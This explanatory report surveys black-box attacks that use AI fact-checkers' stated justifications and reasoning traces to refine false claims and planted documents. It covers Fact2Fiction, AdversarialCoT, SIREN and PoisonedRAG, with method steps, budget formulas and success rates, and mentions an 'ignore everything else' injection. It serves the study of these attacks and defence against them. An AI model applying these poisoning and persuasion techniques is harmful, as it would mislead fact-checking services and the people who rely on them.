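# Using a Black-Box Model's Stated Reasons to Refine Adversarial Inputs

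## What does it mean to use a model's own reasons against it?

Many AI systems judge text, including spam filters, moderation systems, and automated fact-checkers. The target model, or target, is the system whose decision an attacker wants to change. Its verdict is its decision on an input, such as "spam" or "refuted". Systems built on large language models often add a stated reason, a few sentences that explain the verdict. In a reason-guided attack, the attacker uses the stated reason to write or revise an input so that the verdict changes.

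Much of the research concerns fact-checking. The survey *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba et al., 2025) divides an automated fact-checker's work into four stages: picking out a claim worth checking, retrieving evidence, predicting a verdict and, in some designs, writing a justification. The justification helps readers see which evidence counted and decide whether to trust the result. It is also easy to get, even for the author of a false claim. *Fact2Fiction* (He, Li et al., 2025) points to accounts on X, such as @Grok and @AskPerplexity, that answer a submitted claim with a verdict and a justification.

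An adversarial input is one that an attacker has changed slightly so that a model makes the wrong decision about it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology uses the older name "adversarial example" in its classification of attacks on machine learning (NIST (2025)). The attacks in this report need only black-box access, meaning the attacker can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see the model's weights or internal computations. NIST calls such attacks the most practical kind because they use the interface that ordinary users have.

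Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempted cases in which the target gives the verdict the attacker wanted. Papers can define success and select cases differently, so their rates can differ for reasons unrelated to the attack. *AtomEval* (Cen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts any move away from "refuted" as a success, including a move to "not enough information", while the attacker in He and colleagues' work aims for the opposite verdict. *AtomEval* also excludes claims that the target had already misjudged, which left 375 of 400 false claims for one target and 331 for another.

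### The loop

The attacker submits an input, reads the target model's verdict and stated reason, identifies the objection, revises the input to address it, and submits again. The loop ends when the target gives the wanted verdict or the attacker has used up the query budget, which is the number of submissions that rate limits, prices or the experimenter's rules allow. A second language model can read the reasons and revise the inputs, so the procedure can run without a person.

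In an invented town, Port Ellery, the lighthouse is white. An attacker with a budget of five queries submits the claim "The lighthouse at Port Ellery is green." The target returns "refuted", with the reason that the harbour guide describes the tower as white. This objection rests on a single source, so the attacker next submits "The lighthouse at Port Ellery, repainted since the harbour guide went to print, is green." The target again returns "refuted", this time because the guide came out this spring and no source mentions a repainting. The word "refuted" alone would not have revealed either reason. In the third version, the painters finished the green coat last week, too recently for any page to mention it. The target returns "not enough information", and by Cen and colleagues' rule the attack has succeeded with two queries left.

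Chen, Huang and Dhingra (2024), in *Real-time Factuality Assessment from Adversarial Feedback*, built a full version of this loop to make a harder test for fake-news detectors. They started with 431 true NBC News stories from March 2024 and used GPT-4o, then a leading model, in every role. In each round, the generator wrote eight versions of a story with believable factual errors. A filter removed versions that did not contradict the true story or that changed too much of its wording. The detector, which could consult retrieved news articles, scored the remaining versions for plausibility. The most plausible version went on to the next round, with the detector's written rationale added to the generator's instructions. After a plain first rewrite, the loop ran for six rounds.

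In one of their chains, the generator had moved an Iranian parliamentary election to Saudi Arabia. The rationale included the objection that Saudi Arabia has no elected parliament. By the third round, the story was back in Iran, and the error was now in the stated cause of earlier protests. The numerical score was used to choose among finished drafts, while the written rationale guided the next ones.

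### What the target gives away

Attacks differ in how much the attacker learns from the target. The table lists the possibilities from least to most information, using the lighthouse claim as the example.

| What the attacker learns | What it looks like | Kind of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The claim goes out once, and no answer informs its wording | Blind or transfer-based attack |
| A verdict | "Refuted" | Verdict-only attack, also called hard-label or decision-based |
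| A numerical score | "Refuted, 91% confidence" | Score-based attack |
| A stated reason | "Refuted: the harbour guide describes the tower as white" | Reason-guided attack |
| A reasoning trace | The step-by-step text that the model wrote before its answer | Reason-guided attack |

*LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (2026) simulates a "blind" attacker who learns nothing from the system it targets and picks one of 23 persuasion techniques at random to rewrite a claim.

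In a transfer-based attack, the attacker prepares the input on a surrogate model, which the attacker can query freely or even inspect, and then uses it on the target without feedback from the target. The attack works to the extent that the two models make the same mistakes, which is why the text attacks that *SEP-Attack* (2026) reviews use several surrogates at once.

*DECEIVE-AFC* (Ou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines the two ideas. It revises claims using verdicts and justifications from a surrogate fact-checker, and queries the real target only once the claim is finished.

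An attacker who sees only the target's verdict can at least tell when to stop. In the formal problem statement of *PivotAttack* (2026), the attacker sees only the predicted label and must find a rewording that flips it while preserving the meaning, within a query budget B. In Static Deceptor, one of the two attacks in *From Insight to Exploit* (2025), a language model receives the same kind of fixed message after every attempt, stating whether the last rewrite fooled the target and whether it stayed similar enough to the original. *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (Bethany, Choo and colleagues, 2026) allows ten such queries per claim. Under these rules, the attacker learns very little from a failed attempt, because they cannot tell whether it was close to succeeding, or whether the search step failed or the judgement that follows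 it.

A confidence score lets an attacker see whether a change helps. If a new word lowers the target's confidence from 91% to 84%, the attacker keeps the word and looks for another. Yet many deployed systems do not show a score. Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024), in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, observe that a user of a moderated platform would typically see "rejected" and never "27% credible". They deliberately designed their attack to require the score, so that platforms could use it for testing but outsiders could not easily use it against a live system. Public fact-checking bots may show no score but still print a paragraph of explanation.

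Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *RADAR* that a confidence value alone offers little guidance on why a detector caught a fake article or how to revise it. Their system turns the detector's output into a written critique with suspicious words, reasons for the detection and suggestions for the next draft. RADAR is a training method for defenders, and it finds the suspicious words using the detector's internal gradients, which measure how strongly each word affects the output. A black-box attacker can't access these gradients and must rely on whatever explanation the target publishes.

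Some models also show a reasoning trace, which can include considerations missing from the final explanation. *AdversarialCoT* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) targets this reasoning with a single planted document.

The table ranks feedback by how much it discloses, but more disclosure doesn't necessarily make an attack more successful. A score usually comes from the same computation as the verdict, while a stated reason is additional text that can have low faithfulness, meaning it poorly reflects what produced the verdict. In Chen and colleagues' detector, a separate call to the language model wrote the rationale after the scoring. If a target rejects the lighthouse claim because of its clumsy phrasing but cites the harbour guide, an attacker who responds by disputing the guide leaves the clumsy phrasing unfixed.

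### Changing the claim or changing the evidence

In the lighthouse example, the attacker changed the wording of the claim. The other option is to keep the wording and change what the target finds when it looks up the claim.

This second route exists because most current fact-checkers use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The system turns the claim into one or more search queries, collects documents from the web or a stored collection, and passes them to a language model, which uses them to write the verdict and the reason. A sound model may still give a wrong verdict if the documents are false. Poisoning means placing false documents where the search may find them. For Port Ellery, this would be a made-up newsletter item about green paint. NIST keeps an older sense of the word for systems that classify or predict, where poisoning means tampering with the data or the model during training.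 Planting documents for a RAG system does not affect the model's training.

An attacker can use a model's stated reason in either route. It may show which phrase in the claim to change, or which source a planted document has to contradict, as in He and colleagues' attack. Liu and colleagues list "justification-guided" attacks only among attacks on evidence, but their survey excludes fake-news detection. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a broader survey, also covers explanation-guided rewriting of the text itself.

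Researchers disagree about which route is more realistic. Ou and colleagues favour rewording, because an attacker always controls the claim but seldom the evidence. He and colleagues reply in effect that many systems collect evidence from the open web, where anyone can post. Both points hold, but for different attackers. An attacker trying to get one post past a filter will reword it. An attacker who wants a fact-checker to give the wrong answer to everyone who asks about a claim gains nothing from rewording, because other people will ask in their own words.

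### Keeping the false claim false

A "supported" verdict counts as a mistake only if the new text still makes the original false claim. If the attacker's next attempt had been "The lighthouse at Port Ellery is white," the target would have been right to return "supported", because the sentence is true, but a careless count would have recorded a success. "The lighthouse at Port Ellery has been painted" is a less obvious failure, because it only leaves out the one false detail.

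Cen and colleagues measured how often published styles of attack break this rule. They had two language models, GPT-4.1 and the much smaller Mistral-7B, rewrite 400 false claims from FEVER, a standard fact-checking dataset, in five styles. The evidence stayed fixed, and the rewriters got one attempt with no feedback from the target. A program then broke each original claim into small propositions, each with a subject, a relation, an object and any details that affect its truth, such as dates or quantities. It checked whether every proposition could still be recovered from the rewrite. This gives a stricter measure, the validity-aware attack success rate:

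VASR = (1/N) Σ 1[FV(C′ᵢ, Eᵢ) ≠ yᵢ] · H(Cᵢ, C′ᵢ)

N is the number of claims the target originally judged correctly. The middle term is 1 if the target's verdict FV on the rewritten claim C′, given evidence E, differs from the correct label y, and 0 otherwise. H is 1 only if the rewrite keeps every proposition of the original claim C. Without H, the formula is the ordinary success rate.

When Mistral-7B rewrote 375 claims by removing or weakening details, it changed the verdict of a target based on Gemma-7B in 294 cases (78.40%), but only one of those rewrites (0.27% of all claims) kept the false claim. Checking validity can also change the ranking of attackers. In a style that makes claims more complex, Mistral-7B changed the verdict of a target based on BERT, an older and smaller language model, in 90.03% of cases, compared with 57.10% for GPT-4.1. After the validity check, GPT-4.1 led by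 51.66% to 15.11%.

Common shortcuts for checking whether a rewrite preserves meaning miss most of these changes. Cen and colleagues also tried a standard similarity filter, which keeps a rewrite if software rates it as similar enough to the original. But changing one year changes what a sentence claims, even though nearly every word stays the same. For GPT-4.1's detail-removing rewrites against the Gemma target, the filter lowered the success rate only from 41.07% to 40.27%, while the propositional check lowered it to 2.13%. The propositional check agreed with human judges on 87.5% of 400 sampled rewrites, and most of its errors were accepting rewrites that the judges rejected.

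GPT-4.1 then repaired 40 rewrites that had fooled a target by changing the claim. All 40 repaired versions passed the check, but only nine still fooled the target, so much of the rewrites' apparent power came from giving up the false claim. An attacker that can read the target's reasons is probably more likely to give up the claim, though this experiment did not test that. A stated reason tends to name the false detail, and the easiest way to satisfy the objection is to drop that detail.

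A rewrite that passes can still contain additions. The lighthouse claim with the added detail about fresh paint would pass because it still describes the tower as green, but Cen and colleagues would separately record the painting as unsupported content. Ou and colleagues also require the target's justification to remain relevant to the claim, because a nonsensical explanation would alert a human reader.

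Chen and colleagues started with true news, so they had to ensure that each rewrite became false and stayed false. They had GPT-4o check each draft ten times and kept it only if more than eight checks found that it contradicted the true story. The researchers then read all 431 final pairs and removed 29 in which the supposed fake did not contradict the true story. In samples of 100 pairs, about 7% of rewrites had this problem in both the first and the last round, so the later drafts had not fooled the detector by drifting back to the truth. People with access to Google labelled 100 final-round items with 99% accuracy.

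Poisoning avoids the problem for the claim itself because it leaves the wording unchanged. Its difficulty is getting the search step to fetch the planted document.

### From swapped words to written feedback

Attacks of this general kind predate modern language models. NIST traces adversarial examples against spam filters to 2004, when two groups of researchers showed that they could get past simple linear classifiers. In 2013 other researchers found that they could mislead deep neural networks with tiny changes to an image, which they computed from the network's internals. Text was harder to attack this way because words can't be changed by tiny amounts as pixels can, and replacing a single word may change what a sentence means.

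Well-known word-substitution attacks such as TextFooler and BERT-Attack, both from 2020, worked around the difficulty by using the target's confidence scores. They removed words one at a time and measured how much the target's confidence changed, then replaced the most influential words with likely substitutes until the label changed. Przybyła and colleagues note that this took many queries, sometimes several thousand for one text. The results could also be poor. In one of their examples, BERT-Attack replaced "Guardian", the name of a newspaper, with "forward".

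Later methods needed only the model's label, and at first they too swapped single words. Bethany and colleagues credit the first of these to a team that evolved altered sentences over successive generations, keeping the ones that worked. *PivotAttack*, from 2026, still substitutes synonyms, but uses its queries to find the few words that keep the label from changing.

A 2024 study by Przybyła and colleagues illustrates the move to rewriting by language models. They limited each attack to 50 queries because social networks are estimated to accept 10 to 100 posts a day from one user. On news articles averaging 709 words, BERT-Attack changed none of a BERT-based classifier's verdicts within that limit, while rephrasings written by a language model changed 30%. The researchers' main method broke such rephrasings into small edits and used the target's score to choose among them. Human annotators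 compared its output with that of the best word-substitution method and, where they had a preference, judged that it kept the meaning better in 64% to 75% of cases, depending on the task. However, the language model received no feedback from the target, because only the search procedure used the score.

The remaining step was to give the language model the feedback. Ma and colleagues trace this idea to cooperative uses. In Self-Refine (2023), a model criticises its own draft and improves it without retraining. TextGrad (2025) passes written criticism back through a system of several components, much as training passes numerical corrections back through a neural network. Chen and colleagues cite the Self-Refine line of work as the inspiration for their loop. They kept the cycle of draft, criticism and revision, but used a fake-news detector as the critic.

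## How can one published justification help mislead a fact-checker?

A stated reason can help an attacker who reads it only once. In Fact2Fiction (He et al., released in August 2025 and later published at the AI conference AAAI), the attacker submits a claim to the fact-checker and saves its verdict and justification. The attacker then plants false documents written to undercut that justification, so that anyone who later asks about the claim gets the opposite verdict. The attacker never resubmits the claim to check whether the documents worked, and never revises them.

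### Why splitting a claim weakens ordinary poisoning

He and colleagues compare their attack with PoisonedRAG, which Zou and colleagues designed for question-answering systems in general. In PoisonedRAG, a language model writes short passages that support the wrong answer, and the attacker puts the target question in front of each one. The search step usually converts the query and every document into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and fetches the documents whose embeddings are closest to the query's. Starting a passage with the question itself brings its embedding very close to the query's, so the system is likely to fetch it.

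*Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking* (Qazi, McCrae and Nasir, 2026) reports that five such passages per question gave success rates of 90% to 99% against GPT-4. Fact-checking is harder to attack because the target usually receives genuine evidence as well. In *ADMIT*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) ensured that at least half of the retrieved passages were genuine, and PoisonedRAG's success rate against GPT-4o fell to between 43% and 75% on four fact-checking datasets.

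PoisonedRAG also relies on the system searching with the claim as worded. Many newer fact-checkers are agentic, meaning a language model plans the work and chooses the searches. InFact, which won a fact-checking competition in 2024, writes sub-questions about the claim, searches separately for each one, and combines the answers into a verdict. *DEFAME* (Braun, Rothermel and colleagues, 2024) has the model plan a few searches without a fixed list of sub-questions, add summaries of the results to a running report, and reason over the report to reach a verdict. If the verdict is "not enough information", the model plans more searches, for up to three rounds. It writes the justification last, as a short summary of the whole report.

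He and colleagues illustrate the attacker's problem with a claim that Sean Connery wrote a letter refusing to appear in an Apple commercial. A PoisonedRAG passage might say that Connery's friends confirmed the letter exists. But an agentic fact-checker may also ask where the story first appeared, and a passage about Connery's friends is a poor match for that search. The search finds Scoopertino, a satirical website about Apple, which can lead the fact-checker to reject the claim even if false passages have corrupted its answers to other sub-questions.

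The protection is only partial. With planted items equal to 8% of the genuine evidence, PoisonedRAG reversed 57.4% of verdicts in a simple system that searched once with the whole claim. It still reversed 42.4% in DEFAME and 45.3% in InFact.

### Planning the false evidence

Fact2Fiction divides the work between two language-model agents, a planner and an executor. The planner first splits the claim into up to ten sub-questions, much as the target fact-checker would, because it has no access to the target's own list. The two lists don't have to match exactly, and the attack also worked on DEFAME, which never writes such a list.

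Next, the planner writes a false answer to each sub-question, using the justification for the first time. It plans all the answers together, because documents that contradicted each other would weaken the deception. In one example, the target had refuted the claim that New Zealand's new Food Bill bans gardening. Its justification was that the bill put minor limits on community gardening but left people free to grow food for themselves and to trade it. The planner answered that strict registration rules for sharing and trading food severely limit private gardeners too, which contradicts the freedom on which the target had based its verdict. A planner without the justification might answer only that the bill restricts gardening, which repeats the claim without addressing the target's argument.

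The third step divides the budget, which here means the number of documents the attacker can plant. The planner scores each sub-question from 0 to 10 according to how much it mattered in the justification. In the Food Bill case, whether the bill explicitly bans gardening matters more than how the public reacted to it. The planner then shares out the documents in proportion to the scores:

m_k = ⌈ m · w_k / Σ_s w_s ⌉

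Here m is the total budget, m_k is the number of documents for sub-question k, and w_k is that sub-question's weight. The sum runs over all the sub-questions, and the brackets mean rounding up. If the budget is eight documents and three sub-questions score 10, 5 and 5, their shares are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, so they get 4, 2 and 2 documents.

Because the formula always rounds up, it can allocate more documents than the budget allows. Scores of 10, 5 and 4 would give 5, 3 and 2 documents, ten in all. The published algorithm has no step that removes the extra documents. The software may still remove them, since He and colleagues describe their smallest budget as at most one document per claim.

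Finally, the planner generates up to five search queries that the target might use for each sub-question. The executor writes documents of at most 30 words each, phrased like ordinary source material, and starts each with one of these queries. This applies PoisonedRAG's method to sub-questions. Only the answers and the budget depend on the justification, so an attacker could write the sub-questions and search queries from the claim alone.

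### What the attack achieved

The test claims came from AVeriTeC (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023), a dataset of 4,568 real claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had investigated. He et al. used its 500 development claims because the correct labels for the test claims are not public. Each claim comes with a stored collection of material found through Google, averaging 823 items, which the targets searched instead of the live web. For each target, the researchers kept only the claims it had correctly judged "supported" or "refuted" before the attack, which left 269 for DEFAME and 274 for InFact. Both the attacks and the targets used GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model from July 2024.

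The researchers planted roughly 8 to 66 items per claim, equal to 1%, 2%, 4% or 8% of the genuine evidence. An attack succeeded only if it reversed the verdict.

| Planted items, relative to genuine evidence | DEFAME: PoisonedRAG | DEFAME: Fact2Fiction | InFact: PoisonedRAG | InFact: Fact2Fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 33.5% | 42.4% | 35.8% | 46.0% |
| 2% | 40.9% | 52.0% | 43.1% | 54.5% |
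| 4% | 45.0% | 58.4% | 42.3% | 56.6% |
| 8% | 42.4% | 63.6% | 45.3% | 59.9% |

At a 1% budget, Fact2Fiction led by 8.9 percentage points on DEFAME and 10.2 on InFact. If any wrong verdict counts as a failure, including "not enough evidence", it made DEFAME fail on 55.8% of claims and InFact on 65.3%. Some of these systems' weakness has little to do with clever planning, since a naive attack that planted the false claim itself, or a bare denial of a true one, reversed 17.8% of DEFAME's verdicts and 14.6% of InFact's at the same budget.

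At 1%, planted items made up a similar share of the search results under Fact2Fiction and PoisonedRAG. The shares were 64.8% and 65.6% on DEFAME, and 25.4% and 24.7% on InFact. Fact2Fiction's lead must therefore come mostly from what its documents said and which sub-questions they addressed.

Retrieval matters more with larger budgets. PoisonedRAG gains little from extra documents because they all make the same general point about the whole claim. Fact2Fiction can spread extra documents over many sub-questions, if the search finds them. When the researchers began each document with the whole claim instead of a guessed query, success on DEFAME at an 8% budget fell from 63.6% to 49.4%.

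Fact2Fiction is ahead of PoisonedRAG on either reported figure, but the size of its lead is somewhat uncertain. The main experiment gives PoisonedRAG a success rate of 33.5% on DEFAME with a 1% budget, while an appendix lists 25.2%, although the models and budget appear to be the same. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, which is nearly as large as the lead.

### Where to aim and what to write

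To find out which steps mattered, He and colleagues ran the attack with one step removed at a time, a procedure called ablation. One version generated its false answers without using the justification. Another kept the justification-based answers but divided the documents equally among the sub-questions. The table shows how many percentage points each change reduced the attack's success rate by.

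| Planted items, relative to genuine evidence | DEFAME: answers ignore the justification | DEFAME: equal budget | InFact: answers ignore the justification | InFact: equal budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5 | 7.8 | 2.6 | 12.4 |
| 2% | 2.9 | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1.9 |
| 4% | 5.2 | 4.9 | 3.5 | 0.8 |
| 8% | 3.7 | 4.0 | 6.6 | 3.0 |

When documents were scarce, the justification helped more by showing which sub-questions to target than by suggesting what to write. At the 1% budget on InFact, success fell from 46.0% to 33.6% (34 fewer claims) when the documents were divided equally among the sub-questions, but only to 43.4% (seven fewer) when the answers ignored the justification. With the equal division, Fact2Fiction did slightly worse than PoisonedRAG on InFact and only about one point better on DEFAME. At this budget, splitting the claim into sub-questions helped little unless the attacker concentrated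 on the important ones.

The likely reason is that eight documents spread over as many as ten sub-questions come to about one each. The search returns five items per query, so a single false document may appear alongside four genuine ones. Four false documents on the decisive sub-question could outnumber the genuine evidence there. The ablation on InFact fits this explanation, because the planted share of retrieved items barely changed when the budget was equal (24.8%, compared with 25.4%). Similar amounts of false text reached the target, but less of it concerned the points that decided the verdict.

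The pattern doesn't hold at every budget. On InFact, the content of the answers mattered more from 2% upwards. On DEFAME, targeting mattered more at 1% and 2%, and above that the two mattered about equally. An attacker with plenty of documents can cover every sub-question, so choosing which ones to target matters less. Some of the smaller differences may be noise. The 1.5-point difference on DEFAME is only four claims, and the reported significance tests compare each version with PoisonedRAG, not with the full attack.

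He and colleagues summarise the justification's contribution as an improvement of up to 12.4%, which is the equal-budget result on InFact at 1%. That figure doesn't isolate the value of reading the justification, because the comparison was between weights based on the justification and no weights at all. A planner that had seen only the claim could probably also guess that the text of a bill matters more than the public's reaction to it. If so, some of the improvement came from setting priorities, which can be done without the justification. Testing weights guessed from the claim alone would have separated the two effects, but the researchers didn't do this.

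Fact2Fiction also doesn't test a version of the attack that removes both uses of the justification, so the justification's total value is unknown. If the two losses at 1% added up, an attacker without the justification would succeed on about 33% of DEFAME's claims and 31% of InFact's, no better than PoisonedRAG. But the losses may not add up, because targeted answers may work best when several documents repeat them, or good targeting may make the exact wording less important. Comparing Fact2Fiction with PoisonedRAG doesn't show the total value either, because the two attacks also differ in their sub-questions and search queries.

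### From a stored collection to the live web

The experiment gave the attacker a large advantage because the researchers put the false documents directly into the collection that the target searched. A real attacker would have to publish them somewhere the target searches, then wait for someone to ask about the claim again.

Publishing a misleading page may be easier than getting a fact-checker to retrieve it. AVeriTeC's stored evidence comes from nearly 400,000 sources, including sites where anyone can post. Qazi and colleagues cite earlier work showing that an attacker could insert content into Wikipedia snapshots and two large web datasets for under $60 by buying expired domains and timing edits. Those were stored copies, whereas a page planted on the live web also has to rank well in a search engine. The live version of DEFAME reads only the top three Google results for each query, while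 the targets in the experiment used embeddings to pick the five closest matches from a small collection. Starting a document with a guessed query helps it match by embedding, but He and colleagues didn't test whether it would help with Google.

Dates may be another obstacle. Braun and colleagues restricted DEFAME's web searches to pages published before the claim, where the claim's date was known, so the system couldn't find the answer in later coverage. Fact2Fiction's attacker writes its documents after reading the target's verdict on a claim, so a correctly applied date filter would exclude them. But the filter exists to keep benchmarks fair, and a public service that checks breaking news would have good reason to drop it. Real fact-checkers may also consider who published a page. Wu and colleagues list publisher and timestamp among the credibility signals that their text-only experiments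 leave out.

ADMIT shows that an attack can achieve high success against an agentic fact-checker without using its justifications. It tests its passages on a surrogate model and gets no feedback from the target. With five planted passages per claim, it reversed 88% to 94% of verdicts from an agent that wrote its own search queries. These figures can't be compared directly with Fact2Fiction's because the claims, document collections and agents differed. ADMIT also puts likely search queries in front of its passages, which suggests that this step, not the justification, gets planted text retrieved by an agent's varied searches.

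### Newer models

The main results depend heavily on GPT-4o-mini. When He and colleagues ran DEFAME on Gemini-2.0-Flash or DeepSeek-V3 with the same attacker, success at 1% fell to 24.4% and 25.5%, and Fact2Fiction's lead over PoisonedRAG shrank to between three and four percentage points. At 8%, Fact2Fiction still reversed about 46% of verdicts on both models, compared with about 29% for PoisonedRAG. Using a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3, to plan the attack against a GPT-4o-mini target raised success to 50.9% at 1% and 70.6% at 8%. The researchers didn't report a test in which both sides used a stronger model.

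All of these models are now old, and no one appears to have published a rerun of Fact2Fiction on current ones. The nearest test is in *GPE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). *GPE* gave GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash three pieces of evidence for each of 638 claims, with some or all of the evidence replaced by false documents. These included a set in the style of PoisonedRAG, but the attacker didn't use the targets' justifications.

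The newer models were still easy to mislead. When GPT-5.4 judged each claim in a single step, its accuracy fell from 50.2% with clean evidence to 37.9% when one of the three documents was PoisonedRAG-style, and to 8.9% when all three were. Accuracy fell further when a method called SAFE split claims into individual facts, from 49.2% to 21.2% with one false document and 5.8% with three. These figures can't be read as attack success rates, because the models had to choose among six labels and answering "mostly false" instead of "false" counted as an error.

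SAFE's poor results are consistent with He and colleagues' explanation of why splitting a claim into sub-questions helps. They attribute much of the protection to the search step, because a passage about the whole claim is a poor match for a narrow sub-question. Wang and colleagues gave the false documents directly to the model, so the search step could not exclude them.

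## What does revising round after round add?

Fact2Fiction's attacker never revises the planted documents. Song and colleagues posted *AdversarialCoT*, which tests revision, in April 2026 and presented it at the SIGIR conference in July. Its attacker plants a single document, asks the target a question, reads the response and rewrites the document, for up to three rounds. The targets answer questions instead of judging claims, so an attempt succeeds when the target gives the wrong answer the attacker chose.

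The targets are RAG systems built on reasoning models. The attacker can read the reasoning trace (or "chain of thought", "CoT"), the answer and the list of retrieved documents, which together reveal more than a short justification would.

### Two ways to fail

Before planting a document, the attacker asks the target a few questions and notes how its reasoning traces are organised. The traces usually set out the task, go through the documents and compare them, then draw the evidence together. A second language model, Kimi-K2, drafts a document that follows the same pattern but reaches the wrong answer. *Chain-of-Thought Poisoning Attacks against R1-based Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025) described an earlier form of the attack that stopped there. Its premise was that a model might mistake such a document for its own earlier reasoning.

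AdversarialCoT adds a diagnosis after each failure. If the search did not fetch the planted document, the attacker rewrites it to match the question more closely without changing its argument. If the search fetched the document but the target still answered correctly, the trace shows which evidence outweighed it. The attacker then adds an argument against that evidence and imitates the target's style of reasoning more closely.

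Suppose the question is what colour the lighthouse at Port Ellery is, and the planted page says green. If the search doesn't fetch the page, the page may say too much about paint and too little about the lighthouse. If it does, the model might object in its trace that the page has no date, while the harbour guide came out this spring, so the next version would need a date.

Song and colleagues tested the attack on 100 questions from each of three datasets: MS MARCO, made up of real Bing searches, and Natural Questions and HotpotQA, both based on Wikipedia. They targeted three 2025 models, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and GLM4.5, and the search fetched five documents per question. Across the nine combinations of model and dataset, the attack's average success rate rose from 35% with the first draft to 68% after revision.

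On MS MARCO, the attack's success rate rose after revision from 40% to 71% on Qwen3 and from 29% to a reported 59% on GLM4.5. The 59% is probably a misprint, because other figures in the same table give 52%. The search retrieved 92 of the 100 revised documents, and 56.5% of those 92 misled GLM4.5.

### Retrieval times persuasion

That check relies on a simple formula:

success rate = retrieval rate × persuasion rate

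The retrieval rate is the share of planted documents that the search fetches. The persuasion rate is the share of those fetched documents that lead the target to the wrong answer. Multiplying the two gives the share of all planted documents that are fetched and mislead the target. For Qwen3 on MS MARCO, this share was 0.76 × 0.526 = 0.40 for the first drafts and 0.91 × 0.78 = 0.71 for the revised documents.

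Better persuasion mattered more than better retrieval. Better retrieval alone would have given 0.91 × 0.526 = 0.48, a gain of 8 points, while better persuasion alone would have given 0.76 × 0.78 = 0.59, a gain of 19 points. The other 4 of the 31 points depend on both improvements, because a more convincing document helps only if the search fetches it.

The table shows the same calculation for every model that Song and colleagues tested on MS MARCO. The last two are small, with about seven billion parameters each. One is an ordinary chat model, and the other learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

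| Target | First draft | After revision | Better retrieval alone | Better persuasion alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35% | 67% | 43% | 54% |
| Qwen3 | 40% | 71% | 48% | 59% |
| GLM4.5 | 29% | 52% (printed as 59%) | 36% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 53% | 72% | 65% | 59% |
| Qwen-7B-R1-distilled | 56% | 74% | 69% | 60% |

Persuasion contributed more on the three larger models, and retrieval more on the two small ones. When retrieved, the first drafts already misled the small models 72% and 76% of the time, which left less room for revision to improve persuasion.

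Part of the retrieval gain only makes up for a weakness in the attack. In the tests on the small models, the search retrieved a PoisonedRAG document 99% of the time but AdversarialCoT's first draft only 74% of the time, probably because the connecting phrases in a reasoning trace have little to do with the question.

These calculations, which haven't been tested by experiment, assume that documents the search fetched only after revision would have been as persuasive as the rest, and that making a document more relevant doesn't weaken its argument. Song and colleagues leave properly separating the two effects to future work.

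### Smaller gains at a higher cost

Success rose in each of the three rounds, but by less each time, and the cost climbed quickly. Some of this slowdown would happen even if every revision worked equally well, because each round has fewer failures left to fix. On Qwen3, failures on MS MARCO fell from 60 to 29. If each round had fixed the same share of the remaining failures (about 21.5%), the gains would have been 13, 10 and 8 questions.

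Each round takes more computation than the last because the attacking model rereads a growing history of exchanges. If all exchanges are equally long, the model reads six exchanges' worth of text over three rounds (1 + 2 + 3) and 55 over ten. Song and colleagues consider the computation manageable for an attacker with a few valuable targets, but they don't publish figures.

*SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)* (Caville, Kayser and colleagues, 2026) does report figures, for a longer loop. The attacker wants a web-searching assistant to put a particular business first in a list, such as the top five restaurants in a city. The attacker edits a saved copy of one web page that mentions the business, reads the assistant's answer, and edits again, up to 20 times. The edited page always reaches the model, so the experiment tests persuasion but not retrieval. The targets were Claude Haiku 4.5 and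 Claude Sonnet 5. Each of the 124 trials used one of 23 techniques for inserting text.

| Attempts allowed | Successful trials | Share of all trials | New successes per added attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 9.7% | 12 |
| 5 | 40 | 32.3% | 7 |
| 10 | 51 | 41.1% | 2.2 |
| 20 | 62 | 50.0% | 1.1 |

Later attempts were less likely to succeed. Each of attempts 2 to 5 succeeded in about 7% of the trials still running, compared with fewer than 2% for each of attempts 11 to 20. By then, many of the remaining trials probably involved a technique that didn't work on the target at all.

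Failed trials also use most of the computation, because each one runs for all 20 attempts. The 62 failures took 1,240 of the 1,580 attempts. The models processed 443.6 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write), or about seven million per success. The target model processed 87% of these, since it read a full set of web pages on every attempt.

One successful run shows how an attacker can use the target's answers. Sonnet had cited review counts and star ratings when it chose rival tour operators. The attacker first added general praise to the page, but its business got only an honourable mention. On the seventh attempt the attacker invented similar figures for the business, which then came second. Repeating the claim all over the page pushed the business off the list, and a more restrained version put it first on the ninth attempt.

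A loop that stops at the first success will also count some lucky results as successes. When Caville and colleagues replayed each of the 62 winning edits ten times, the business came first in 94% of replays on Haiku but only 58% on Sonnet. The edits still had an effect, because the business never came first in 160 replays of the unedited pages. Song and colleagues report no such replays, so some of AdversarialCoT's later successes may also be luck.

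### What the comparisons leave open

AdversarialCoT's largest reported lead over earlier attacks is 23 percentage points, on the small reasoning model, where it reached 74% and PoisonedRAG reached 51%. But Song and colleagues used revision only in their own attack, and its first draft reached 56%, just five points ahead of PoisonedRAG. On the ordinary small model, the first draft reached 53%, below both PoisonedRAG's 58% and the 65% reached by a planted document with a simple instruction to ignore everything else.

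Most of the lead therefore appeared during revision, and PoisonedRAG might also have improved with three more rounds. Song and colleagues say their feedback method applies to documents written as reasoning, and they leave revising the other attacks to future work. But a trace showing why the target rejected an ordinary false article would presumably help an attacker rewrite that article too.

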